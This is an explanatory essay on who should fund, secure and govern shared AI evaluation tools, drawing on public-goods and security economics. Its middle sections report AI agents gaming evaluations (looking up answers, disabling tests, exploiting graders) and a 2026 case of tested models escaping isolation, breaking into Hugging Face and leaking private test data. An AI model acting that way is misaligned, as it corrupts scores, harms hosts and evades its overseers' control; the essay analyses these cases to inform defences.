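# Who should fund, secure and govern the shared infrastructure of AI evaluation

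## The shared tools of AI evaluation and why they are hard to fund

AI evaluation is the testing of AI models to learn what they can do, how reliably they do it and what harm they might cause. Much of it relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. People use benchmarks to compare models, which works only if others use the same test. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission, makes this agreement part of its definition of a benchmark, which is typically something a community of researchers has chosen as its common framework.

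Evaluators seldom build everything they need for such a comparison. They download test data from an online repository, run it with other people's software, send answers to servers that keep the correct ones hidden, and look up rivals' scores on public rankings. These shared tools are the infrastructure of evaluation, and many more organisations use them than pay for them. Their security became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which runs one of the main repositories of test data, to look for the test's answers (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

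### One benchmark, from its authors to a published score

Grégoire Mialon and colleagues released the benchmark GAIA in 2023 to test AI assistants that can browse the web, read files and use other tools. It has 466 questions at three levels of difficulty, according to Steel.dev's page on the benchmark. Each question has a single short answer (a few words, a number or a list), so a program can mark responses by comparing them with the correct answer. The researchers published the answers to about 165 questions and withheld the other 300 or so.

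The questions then have to be stored where others can download them. A repository is an online service that stores and distributes models, datasets and benchmarks. GAIA's files are on Hugging Face, where the benchmark's page has shown about 14,200 downloads of the question set. The organisation that operates a repository, a ranking or a test server is its host. The host of a big repository is usually a company that stores public data for free and sells other services. A great deal of evaluation material ends up on Hugging Face. EveryEvalEver, a database of more than 22,000 model results from across the field, is also there, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

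A laboratory that wants a GAIA score also needs a harness, the software that runs a model on a benchmark and scores the result. For a plain chatbot, this can be a short program that sends each question, collects the reply and compares it with the answer key. GAIA is harder to run because it tests agents, which are AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a code interpreter or a browser. The harness has to give the agent a machine to work on, record what it does and handle crashes. A team centred on Princeton University built a harness for nine agent benchmarks, including GAIA. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs across nine models, spread over hundreds of virtual machines to cut the time from weeks to hours. Setting up one benchmark could take a person a week. The team also repaired bugs in other people's logging and model-access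 software, and several agents broke and needed fixing when OpenAI dropped a setting from two of its models.

Universities, companies and government institutes all write harnesses. IBM Research counts more than two dozen, and says scores on nominally the same test can differ by up to 20 percentage points. Researchers at Hugging Face found conflicting scores for a single LLaMA model on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and after a long search traced the conflict to different harnesses. Agents' scores also vary with the scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control logic around the model. On *GAIA Benchmark*, the Princeton team's results page, one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 64.24% inside one agent and 35.76% inside another. Anyone comparing models therefore needs others to have used the same software, which is a good part of the reason for sharing it.

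GAIA publishes all its questions but only some of the answers. A laboratory can mark its own work on the questions with published answers. For the rest, it uploads its answers to a test server, which compares them with the hidden key and returns a percentage score. A held-out test is one whose questions or answers are kept from the people and models being tested. Its custodian is whoever holds the hidden material and decides who may use it. GAIA's custodian is the team that created it, but a company or a public institute may be the custodian of other tests.

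The secrecy is meant to limit contamination, the presence of test material in what a model trained on or can look up, which makes its score misleading. An agent with a browser can look up answers it has not memorised. On AssistantBench, another of the nine benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents had located the correct answer in the published dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper online, instead of working it out. GAIA's ranking based on public questions has meanwhile closed because it was "no longer informative", according to its leaderboard page.

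Test results end up on a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score. Benchmark developers often run their own, and universities and companies run others that cover many tests. On GAIA's leaderboard, a system that combines four models scored 93.36% in an entry dated June 3, 2026, getting about 20 of the hidden questions wrong.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) calls evaluation a shared measurement infrastructure and traces who uses its scores: developers judge their own progress, buyers choose products, investors and foundations decide where to place money, regulators decide where to intervene and journalists report who is ahead. Most buyers cannot check a model's abilities themselves, so they rely heavily on the score. Eriksson and colleagues point out that benchmarks will also help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk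 under the European Union's AI Act. All of these users can look up a score on a public leaderboard for free.

### Public goods, club goods and common-pool resources

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others, and whether the supplier can exclude people who do not pay without incurring excessive cost. A public good, such as street lighting, is one that people can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can easily exclude non-payers. A theatre performance is a club good, because the theatre can turn people away at the door but one spectator's enjoyment takes nothing from the next, at least until the seats run out. Fish in the open sea are a common-pool resource, because nobody can easily keep boats out and every fish caught leaves fewer for others.

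| | Hard to keep non-payers out | Easy to keep non-payers out |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's use leaves as much for others** | Public good: street lighting; a published benchmark; an open-source harness; the security of a shared host | Club good: a theatre performance; the scoring service of a test server |
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | Common-pool resource: fish in the sea; a hidden test set, approximately | Private good: a meal; an hour of rented computing |

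Published benchmarks and harnesses are close to pure public goods. A thousand laboratories can download the same question file without using it up, and once it is on the internet nobody can withdraw it. GAIA asks users not to repost the public questions or train models on them, but the request can't be enforced. Open-source harness code spreads in the same way. When the Princeton team fixed faults in a common library, everyone who used the library got the repair, including companies with far larger budgets than a university group. Running a harness, however, takes computing time, which is a private good that each evaluator pays for itself.

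The operator of a test server can refuse access to it. In *Request Submission Permission*, a developer called lliangchen asked GAIA's team for access after seeing the message that the account "is not authorized to submit on GAIA". An operator that controls access can also charge for it, so fees could in principle fund part of the infrastructure.

The boundaries between the boxes in the table can move. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods*, by Rayamajhee and Paniagua, draws on the work of the political economists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom to argue that whether a supplier can exclude people is a matter of degree and depends on current technology and institutions. Putting a benchmark behind a login page moves it towards the club goods, and publishing its answers moves it back permanently. But a fee has a drawback that no technology removes. One more reader of a leaderboard adds very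 little to its cost, so a price that turns a reader away loses some benefit and saves almost nothing. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* concludes that standard price theory in effect "commends free riding" on such goods. A charge for reading scores would also drive off some of the buyers and journalists whose attention makes a leaderboard worth entering. At a price of zero, though, nobody earns a living by supplying the leaderboard.

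Hidden tests differ from the other shared tools because each exposure of their contents makes later scores less trustworthy. A leak is the most obvious way to expose them, but ordinary use can do it more slowly. GAIA has about 300 hidden answers, so each is worth about a third of a percentage point, and the leaderboard shows scores to two decimal places. A team could change one answer, resubmit and see from the score whether the change was right. With enough submissions, it could reconstruct much of the answer key. Custodians can slow this down, for example by capping submissions.

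Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the wear into a formula. They write the power of a question to tell the leading models apart as

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the ability of the best current models, and φ is a hump-shaped function that peaks where the two are equal. A question that every model answers correctly separates none of them, and neither does one that defeats them all. The last quantity, z, runs from 0 to 1 and stands for exposure, meaning how predictable the question has become to developers or models. At z = 0.5 a question has lost half its power, and at z = 1 it contributes nothing. The weighted sum over all questions is the benchmark's validity, B. Random error in the scores has a variance proportional to 1/B², so if validity falls by half, that variance quadruples. Esposito and Zhang chose these shapes to make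 the logic clear and did not estimate them from test results, so the formula gives the direction of the wear and leaves its speed open.

It also separates two processes that are easily confused. Progress in AI raises c, which would make even a perfectly secret test less informative. This may already have happened to a large extent with GAIA, on which one system scores 93%. Exposure raises z, and it is the only one of the two processes in which one user's conduct harms the others. A laboratory that extracts extra information from the server gets all of the advantage and bears a small part of the damage, like a fishing crew that takes another haul from shared waters. A custodian can bar a laboratory from the server much more easily than anyone can keep boats off an ocean, but that difference disappears once the test leaks.

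The security of the host is itself a public good. A host cannot protect the answer key only for the laboratories that contribute, because they and the non-contributors all depend on the same key. Buyers and regulators who have never had an account with the host also benefit. How to supply this good depends on how separate efforts combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, distinguishes three cases for computer systems generally: reliability may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the smallest effort (the "weakest link") or on the largest (the "best shot"). Evaluation has examples of all three. When many people search the web for stray copies of a test, their efforts add up. A single thorough audit of a common harness can serve all its users. But if five organisations hold copies of the same hidden test, an intruder needs to breach only the worst defended,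 so spending more on the best defended adds very little security.

### Why nobody pays: twenty laboratories and one leak

Free riding means benefiting from a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. It can arise even among people who all want the good and understand the situation. Suppose 20 laboratories rely on one hidden test. If the answers leak, each laboratory loses $1 million because it has to discard results and find another way to prove what its models can do. Preventing the leak would cost $5 million and save the group $20 million, a net gain of $15 million.

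No single laboratory will pay the whole $5 million, though, because it would save itself only $1 million. If all 20 split the bill equally, each would pay $250,000 to avoid a $1 million loss and end up $750,000 ahead. But a laboratory would do better still if it refused to pay and the other 19 covered the bill at about $263,000 each, because it would then keep the full $1 million. If the others did not go ahead, its own $250,000 would prevent nothing. Holding back therefore looks cheaper whatever a laboratory expects the rest to do, and if all 20 reason this way, nobody pays and the answers leak.

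The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *The Free Rider Problem*, gives three conditions under which an incentive to free-ride is likely. Each member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute; its own contribution probably costs it more than it gets back; and its decision has little effect on what the others do. The third condition is the easiest to change. If six laboratories each agreed to pay only if the other five did, they could cover the bill at about $833,000 each and still come out about $167,000 ahead, even if the other 14 paid nothing. Twenty laboratories are few enough to meet in person. But the entry also describes a reluctance to be the "sucker" whose money others live off, which can prevent a deal that would leave every contributor better off.

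Esposito and Zhang reach the general result by similar reasoning. A planner who counted everyone's benefit would keep spending on a benchmark's validity until the last dollar produced only a dollar of benefit. A private producer captures only a fraction, α, of that benefit and so stops earlier. In the example above, α is one twentieth, because a laboratory that paid would create $20 million of benefit and keep $1 million. The proof requires only that α be less than 1. Whether the shortfall is trivial or serious depends on how far α is below 1, which the proof does not establish.

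The field already has more than two dozen harnesses, and EveryEvalEver covers some 2,200 benchmarks, many of them variants of popular ones. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, suggests one reason there can be so many tools even though shared goods are hard to fund. People will contribute to a shared good if they also get a private reward, as when a trade union offers its members cheap insurance. Someone who creates a new benchmark gets a publication and some reputation. The person who keeps an old one running, patches its server or checks who has been downloading it gets far less of either. If this is right, there should be plenty of new tools and a good deal of duplication, while money and effort should be scarcest for maintenance and security. Consistent with this, Kapoor and colleagues complain that evaluators keep rebuilding the same infrastructure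 and that leaderboards often lack the latest models.

Free riders are also hard to punish. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI collectively, treats benchmarks, leaderboards and model repositories as a commons and finds that the communities sharing them can do little to non-contributors beyond excluding them socially. It adds that the best-resourced users capture a disproportionate share of the value. This imbalance could also help with funding, because a user with a great deal at stake may be willing to pay alone.

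Suppose one of the 20 laboratories stands to lose $6 million from a leak, perhaps because its sales depend on the test, while the other 19 still stand to lose $1 million each. It can now buy the whole $5 million of protection and come out $1 million ahead, whatever the rest do. The protection prevents the leak, which saves the other 19 a total of $19 million without their paying anything. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". According to Wikisum's notes on Olson, this means that a member would gain more from the good than it would cost to provide it alone.

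This solution is fragile. The example has so far assumed that a leak is certain. If a leak is only a risk, the large laboratory will pay alone only when the chance of one exceeds five in six, because only then does its expected loss exceed $5 million. For the group as a whole, which now has $25 million at stake, protection is worth buying once the chance exceeds one in five. Between those two figures, protection is worth the money for the group but not for any single member. A second large laboratory does not necessarily help, since each may wait for the other to pay. A laboratory that does pay the full bill will also expect some say in how the host runs the test, even though its own models are among those being ranked.

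### Who pays, who does the work and who decides

Paying for a shared tool, securing it and controlling it are separate jobs, and the Princeton project already divides them. Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes funded the project, and OpenAI gave credits for running its models. The researchers wrote the harness and decide which results to mark as verified. They store their records of what the agents did on Hugging Face, so a company that had no part in the research is largely responsible for protecting those files.

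Any plan for the shared infrastructure has to settle who pays for it, who does the security work, from patching servers to watching for intruders, and who decides on access and publication. Those last decisions include which laboratories may take a hidden test, who may inspect the questions, and when a score or a breach becomes public. Settling one question doesn't settle the others. For example, a government could pay a company to guard a test whose authors still choose who may take it. But the choice of payer can still affect decisions about access and publication because, as Dave and colleagues note, evaluators who take money from the developers they test may face a conflict of interest.

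Competing proposals for funding, securing and governing the shared tools fall into four broad groups. The first would leave security to the companies that host the tests, because they control the machines, would lose customers after a breach and can recover the cost from their paid services. The second is a pooled fund, modelled on funds for open-source software, through which companies, foundations and governments would give grants to the people who already maintain the tools. The third would rely on government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or CAISI, the AI testing centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Taxpayers would bear the cost, and public officials would hold the hidden tests. The fourth is an industry consortium or independent clearing house that would collect fees from its members or users, keep the test material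 secure and apply the same access rules to every developer.

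## What happens when AI agents can reach the tests

An AI agent that can reach test material may look up the answers, so that its score no longer measures its ability. It may spread hidden questions or answers, which spoils the benchmark for everyone who uses it. It may also harm the host and customers who have nothing to do with AI testing. These losses fall on different people, who are not always the ones who could have prevented them.

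### Scores that agents did not earn

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reviewed its own records to see how often agents had cheated. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe the AI tool CAISI built to search transcripts, the step-by-step logs of an agent's actions. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its designers built it. An agent can meet this definition without breaking a stated rule, and an honest misunderstanding distorts the score just as much.

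Some of the agents found information that gave away the answer, which CAISI calls solution contamination. Others exploited a fault in the automatic scoring, which it calls grader gaming.

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of logs with a success due to cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Searched the web for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
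| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks in order to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting a specified security flaw) | Crashed the server by other means | 4.8% |

Most of these shares are small, but 4.8% of all attempts can be a large part of an agent's successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts on CVE-Bench, and 4.8 of those percentage points come from cheating. About one in six of its successes is then false, and its score without them is 25.2%. Another agent that scored 27% without cheating would rank below it despite being better at the task.

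CAISI published these figures in 2025, and newer models may well cheat more. NIST's *Background* to the work describes an experiment in which a team from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic altered well-known benchmarks so that a model could succeed only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary tests, where an agent can also succeed honestly, but the link with capability is a bad sign for future tests. NIST also reports that Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught some models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked access to Hugging Face, their performance fell by about 15%, though NIST does not specify whether the drop was across whole benchmarks or only on the affected questions.

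An evaluator can prevent much of this without anyone else's help. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and limits internet access in its hacking tests to installing software and visiting approved sites, according to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It also rewrote its instructions after finding that it had never told models not to look up the answers to Cybench. But agents also use the internet legitimately, for example to read documentation, so a test without it may understate what they can do in practice. Evaluators also need to agree on the restrictions if they want to compare scores. CAISI had left the internet on for SWE-bench Verified, and it learned that other evaluators ran the test offline only by reading their transcripts.

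Free riding is a smaller obstacle here than with most shared tools, because the evaluator who pays for the checks also gets the more accurate score. The exception is a developer testing its own model, since the developer may prefer a higher score to an accurate one.

### Hidden answers that get out

An evaluator who catches an agent cheating can throw out the run and repeat it, but repeating a run doesn't fix a leak of hidden test material. In Esposito and Zhang's formula, a leak permanently raises exposure for every later user of the test. Reading transcripts also helps little, because a model trained on the answers can produce them without looking anything up.

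The custodian may not know who has a copy of a leaked test. It must then choose between publishing scores that could be false and retiring a test that could still be sound. An unexploited leak can therefore do almost as much damage as an exploited one.

NIST suggests that benchmark developers consider releasing solutions only on request, to keep them away from models and out of training data. But CAISI's tool detected cheating better when it had the intended solutions for comparison, so the people checking for cheating need copies too. Each approved copy is another place the answers can leak from, which worsens the weakest-link problem Varian described.

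### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, one set of tests led to the exposure of private evaluation data and damage to a host. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can turn security flaws into working attacks. To find out the most the models could do, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it applies to its public products. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems.

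Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had concluded that an autonomous AI system was responsible but did not know which model was driving it. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the breach had affected its data. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate. It traced the break-in to its own agents on July 20 and admitted this publicly on July 21. The attack had peaked between July 11 and July 13, so OpenAI took about a week to learn what its models had done.

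OpenAI could have known about the problem sooner. It acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training, but not in these evaluations.

Accounts differ on why the agents broke in. OpenAI (2026) said in its July 21 statement that they were looking for the solutions to ExploitGym. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that investigated at OpenAI's request, concluded that the agents could already produce an answer for any task without solving it properly, and broke in mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer into accepting those answers. OpenAI's August report still treats the search for solutions as a main cause, but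 it agrees that most of the agents already had the correct answers and were worried about the scorer. The worry was misplaced, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had reached its answer. The break-in did not improve the models' scores, but it suggests that a host has to guard scoring software as carefully as answer keys.

The benchmark's difficulty also played a part. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI believes the agents took bigger risks because they rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Marking or removing such tasks would lose little information for now, but the ones that do have solutions would be useful for testing stronger models later. ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in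 OpenAI's use of the benchmark, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, so they could not have supervised the tests.

During the break-in, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI has since released, copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset on the same site. OpenAI's post does not name the benchmark or give the number of people who downloaded the copy. A custodian would need this information to decide whether to retire the test.

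Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. This matters to the many evaluators who download those files, because an altered answer key could corrupt scores without anyone noticing. The findings are less reassuring about hidden tests, which lose their value once someone reads them, even if nothing is changed. Hugging Face also reported these findings while it was still investigating whether the attack had affected customers' data.

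### The clean-up and who paid for it

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the compromised credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It brought in outside forensic specialists, reported the attack to law enforcement and improved its alarms so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. Many people depend on this one host, which had 18 million individual users and 200,000 business customers by September, according to Fortune (2026).

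For the investigation, Hugging Face's staff wanted an AI model to go through a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters unexpectedly blocked the requests, because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

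Willison considers this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software. Hugging Face drew a more limited lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. It said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. A large AI company can keep such a model ready more easily than a university group that runs a leaderboard with borrowed computing time and no security staff.

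Providers could instead relax the filters for defenders they have vetted. OpenAI runs such a scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and added Hugging Face to it after the incident so that the host could use OpenAI's models to improve its defences. By then Hugging Face had started its reconstruction with open models. Such a scheme is most useful to a host that joins before an attack, so somebody has to decide in advance which hosts qualify.

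OpenAI also paused parts of its training for two weeks, tightened the isolation of its test environments and extended its monitoring. As Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), staff who receive an alert must now stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company expected the new controls to increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%. It told reporters that the controls were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, and it also cited the hacking abilities of Astra, a model it had not yet released.

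OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may be too optimistic, since the company used lessons from the breach to improve the monitoring. Still, the estimate suggests that the developer running a test can sometimes stop an attack before the host sees any sign of it, regardless of who should pay for the monitoring.

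Most of the known spending went on OpenAI's own inquiry. The company used 3 million hours of processor time to examine its logs, and three experts estimated that this time was worth between $4 million and $15 million, according to Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). Some of that may have come out of OpenAI's existing research budget. In its disclosure, Hugging Face did not say how much its own work cost.

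Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for the full records of what the agents did and for $100 million in computing power for the Hugging Face community to build defences. He did not ask for cash, as TechSpot pointed out, and he did not sue. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared in late July. It later gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts to study, which is much less than releasing the records to all researchers. No public record up to November 2026 shows OpenAI paying any of Hugging Face's costs.

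The courts may yet make OpenAI pay, though not necessarily to the host. A public interest law group sued over the breach in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California sued on November 16, calling OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance. According to Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California*, the state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and to impose penalties based on what it earned from the riskiest parts of its business. Farrell mentions no claim on Hugging Face's behalf. OpenAI replied that California had singled it out for problems that other big AI companies also face.

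### How often this might happen

The incident shows that AI agents can break into a major host during a test without being told to, and that a capable developer can fail to notice for a week. It is much weaker evidence of how often such break-ins will occur.

Suppose that serious break-ins happen at random but at a steady average rate, and that July's was the only one in a year of testing agents this capable. The standard 95% confidence interval for that rate then runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 break-ins a year, or from one every 40 years to one every nine weeks. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because the one-year period is a guess and people are making the calculation because a break-in happened, which pushes the estimate up.

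The rate is also unlikely to stay steady. OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, a lot of computing power and some tasks that may have been impossible. Few evaluations combine all these conditions. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. But OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and their users may not monitor them.

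Lesser cases appear to be more common. OpenAI found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the same incident, and a few more in other evaluations. In a separate test run by the security firm Irregular, a configuration mistake left internet access open and an OpenAI model attacked a real website that shared its name with a fictional target, according to Hexnode. Anthropic found three cases of its own only because it searched for them after the July breach, so the known total is probably too low. None of these cases makes another attack on the scale of July's likely, and OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else as severe.

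In the example of the 20 laboratories, one of which had $6 million at stake, $5 million of protection was worth buying for the group if the chance of a leak exceeded 20%. The range above corresponds to a yearly chance of between 2.5% and more than 99%, so a single incident is not enough to tell whether the money would be well spent. A better estimate would require counting comparable tests and near misses, and most of that information is in the developers' own logs.

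## The case for leaving security to the companies that host the tests

Only the host can do most of the security work on its own servers. It knows where each dataset sits and who normally reads it, and it can cancel a stolen password or disconnect a machine within minutes, without asking anyone's permission. An outside body would have to learn the system first and would need its own access, which would give an intruder another account to steal. In July 2026, Hugging Face noticed the break-in days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

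The host can also avoid the free-rider problem, because it can pay for security without first getting 20 laboratories to split the bill. It sells storage, computing or private testing to customers who want their data kept secure, and the same engineers and alarms protect the public benchmarks. A breach could drive those customers away, so the host has a continuing reason to spend on security. A fund or a government programme would have to create that incentive another way.

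### What the hosts offer and where the money comes from

Hugging Face's recent work on leaderboards shows how much a host can add to the shared tools. *Community Evals* (2026) announced a system for gathering scores that often disagreed and were scattered across papers, company announcements and testing sites. Benchmark authors add a small file to their dataset that specifies how to run the test. The file's format comes from Inspect, an open-source harness that UK AISI created. Scores sit in similar files alongside each model, and the site collects them into a leaderboard on the benchmark's own page. Hugging Face decides which benchmarks can take part, and started with a shortlist of four.

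On Hugging Face, anyone can submit a score for anyone's model. The score appears with a "community" label while the model's owner considers it, and the owner can reject the submission and hide the result. The site keeps a history of every change. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a score gets a "verified" badge only if the test ran with Inspect on Jobs, the company's service for renting computers. The badge shows that the test ran under known conditions, but it doesn't show that the model had never seen the questions. Hugging Face acknowledges that the system won't stop developers from training on test sets.

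Benchmark authors provide very little of a hosting company's revenue. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) lists extra storage for public files from $12 per terabyte a month, and a text benchmark like GAIA takes up a tiny fraction of a terabyte. Companies that store large models or private data are worth far more to the host.

Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, has a rich owner instead, Google. According to Google's *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle*, people who build a benchmark there can use leading models for free, up to a quota. Kaggle also has a grant programme for researchers who need more. 71North, a university partnership studio, says Kaggle gives these researchers extra computing and keeps the leaderboard up to date for them. Academics get little credit for such maintenance, and it continues for as long as Google wants to pay for it.

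Arena, formerly LMArena, has turned its leaderboard into a large business. Visitors compare two anonymous models' responses and vote for the better one. They get free access to the models, and Arena sells analysis of the votes to AI laboratories and other companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million, more than triple the rate in December. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). When the company launched its paid service, it promised to keep the public leaderboard free.

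That income is less dependable than it looks. Customers pay according to how much testing they use, so Sacra, which analyses private companies, links Arena's revenue to the timing of model releases. Arena also has to pay other companies for access to many of the models its visitors try. Its customers include the laboratories it ranks, which creates a possible conflict of interest.

Scale AI pays for hidden tests out of a wider business in training data and evaluation. Its first leaderboards used private questions "all funded and developed by Scale", according to Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024). Testing a model on its developer's servers means sending it the questions, which may stay in the developer's logs. To reduce this risk, Scale by default ranked a model only if none of its developer's models had been tested on those questions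 before. A company that owns the questions and runs the test can enforce such a rule by itself. But Scale is not entirely separate from the developers, since Meta agreed in 2025 to buy a 49% non-voting stake, according to the encyclopedia entry *Scale AI*.

These companies clearly have money for security, but it is harder to establish how much of it they would choose to spend. An economic model of security spending helps answer that question.

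### How much a host would choose to spend

The expected loss from a breach is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. A 10% chance of $40 million in damage is an expected loss of $4 million. Spending on security lowers the probability, but each further dollar usually achieves less than the one before, because a sensible company fixes the cheapest and most dangerous weaknesses first. The company should stop spending more when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar.

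Two accounting professors turned this reasoning into the standard model of the subject in 2002. Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, write v for the probability of a breach without extra spending and S(z) for the probability after spending z. If D is the damage, the company chooses z to make

(v − S(z)) × D − z

as large as possible. The first part is the expected loss that the spending prevents, and the second is its cost. The model assumes that no amount of money makes a breach impossible, as the University of Maryland (2024) explains.

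A simple version shows what happens when a breach also harms people other than the host. All amounts are in millions of dollars. Let L be the expected loss with no extra spending, and let spending z reduce it to L/(1 + z). The total cost is then

z + L/(1 + z).

One more unit of spending costs 1 and prevents a loss of L/(1 + z)². The two are equal when (1 + z)² = L, so the total cost is lowest at z = √L − 1.

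A host that expects to lose 4 will spend √4 − 1 = 1. This halves its expected loss to 2 and lowers its total cost from 4 to 3. Spending more would raise that total. But a breach would also hurt laboratories, benchmark authors and people who rely on the scores. If everyone's expected loss, including the host's, is 25, the best amount to spend is √25 − 1 = 4. The total cost to everyone is 1 + 12.5 = 13.5 if the host spends 1, and 4 + 5 = 9 if it spends 4.

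The table shows what would happen if the host had to count more of the loss as its own.

| Expected loss the host counts | What it spends | Loss that remains for everyone | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| 9 | 2 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| 16 | 3 | 6.25 | 9.25 |
| 25 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

These figures are illustrative, and no host has published real ones. The result depends mainly on how much of the loss falls on the host and how much each dollar of spending reduces the risk. If each dollar reduced the risk four times as much, the host's choice would lead to a total cost to everyone of 7, against a best possible 4.75. If each dollar did only a quarter as much, the host would spend nothing and the total cost would be 25, when spending 6 would have reduced it to 16. The model also assumes that the host knows its risk, but a single serious break-in leaves that risk very uncertain.

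Gordon and Loeb are best known for finding that a company should generally spend no more on security than about 37% of its expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later account of the model, explains that they showed this for two broad families of curves and that mathematicians have since extended it to many more. The limit is of little use for identifying a host that spends too little to protect other people. In the example, the host spends 25% of its own expected loss, while the best amount for everyone is 16% of everyone's expected loss, and both are within the limit. The research collection *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015) includes a version of the model that addresses this problem by adding outsiders' losses.

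The commercial argument works best when the people harmed by a breach are the host's paying customers. A business whose private model leaks can cancel its contract, but a regulator who relied on a spoiled score may not have one, and the host loses almost no revenue if researchers who publish a free benchmark leave. Even paying customers have little leverage if they have no comparable host to switch to.

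### One large host or many small ones

Hosting appears to be concentrated. Hugging Face has 18 million users. Grand Challenge, a specialist host that has run more than 350 medical-imaging competitions, has a little over 100,000, according to its *Challenge Policy & Pricing*. User numbers are a rough guide, since many people on Hugging Face never open a benchmark. A better measure would be the share of widely used tests for which each host holds the only working copy.

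The obvious objection to relying on one dominant host is that a breach there can reach almost everyone, and harmful files can spread through it quickly. In May 2026 someone uploaded an imitation of an OpenAI privacy tool to Hugging Face, with a program inside that stole information from Windows computers. It was the site's top trending item for 18 hours and recorded about 244,000 downloads, according to SkillSafe's *Open-OSS/privacy-filter*. There were probably far fewer victims, because a download doesn't always mean that someone ran the program. But a benchmark file containing hostile code could spread the same way. The case also weakens the claim that hosts act within minutes, because Hugging Face removed the files only after an outside security firm, HiddenLayer, reported them.

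Splitting the tests among many small hosts could make security worse, however, because of the weakest-link problem. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this problem in 1983 with an island where each resident builds the stretch of sea wall in front of their own land, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. Varian, who took the idea from Hirshleifer, found that adding participants makes a weakest-link system less reliable.

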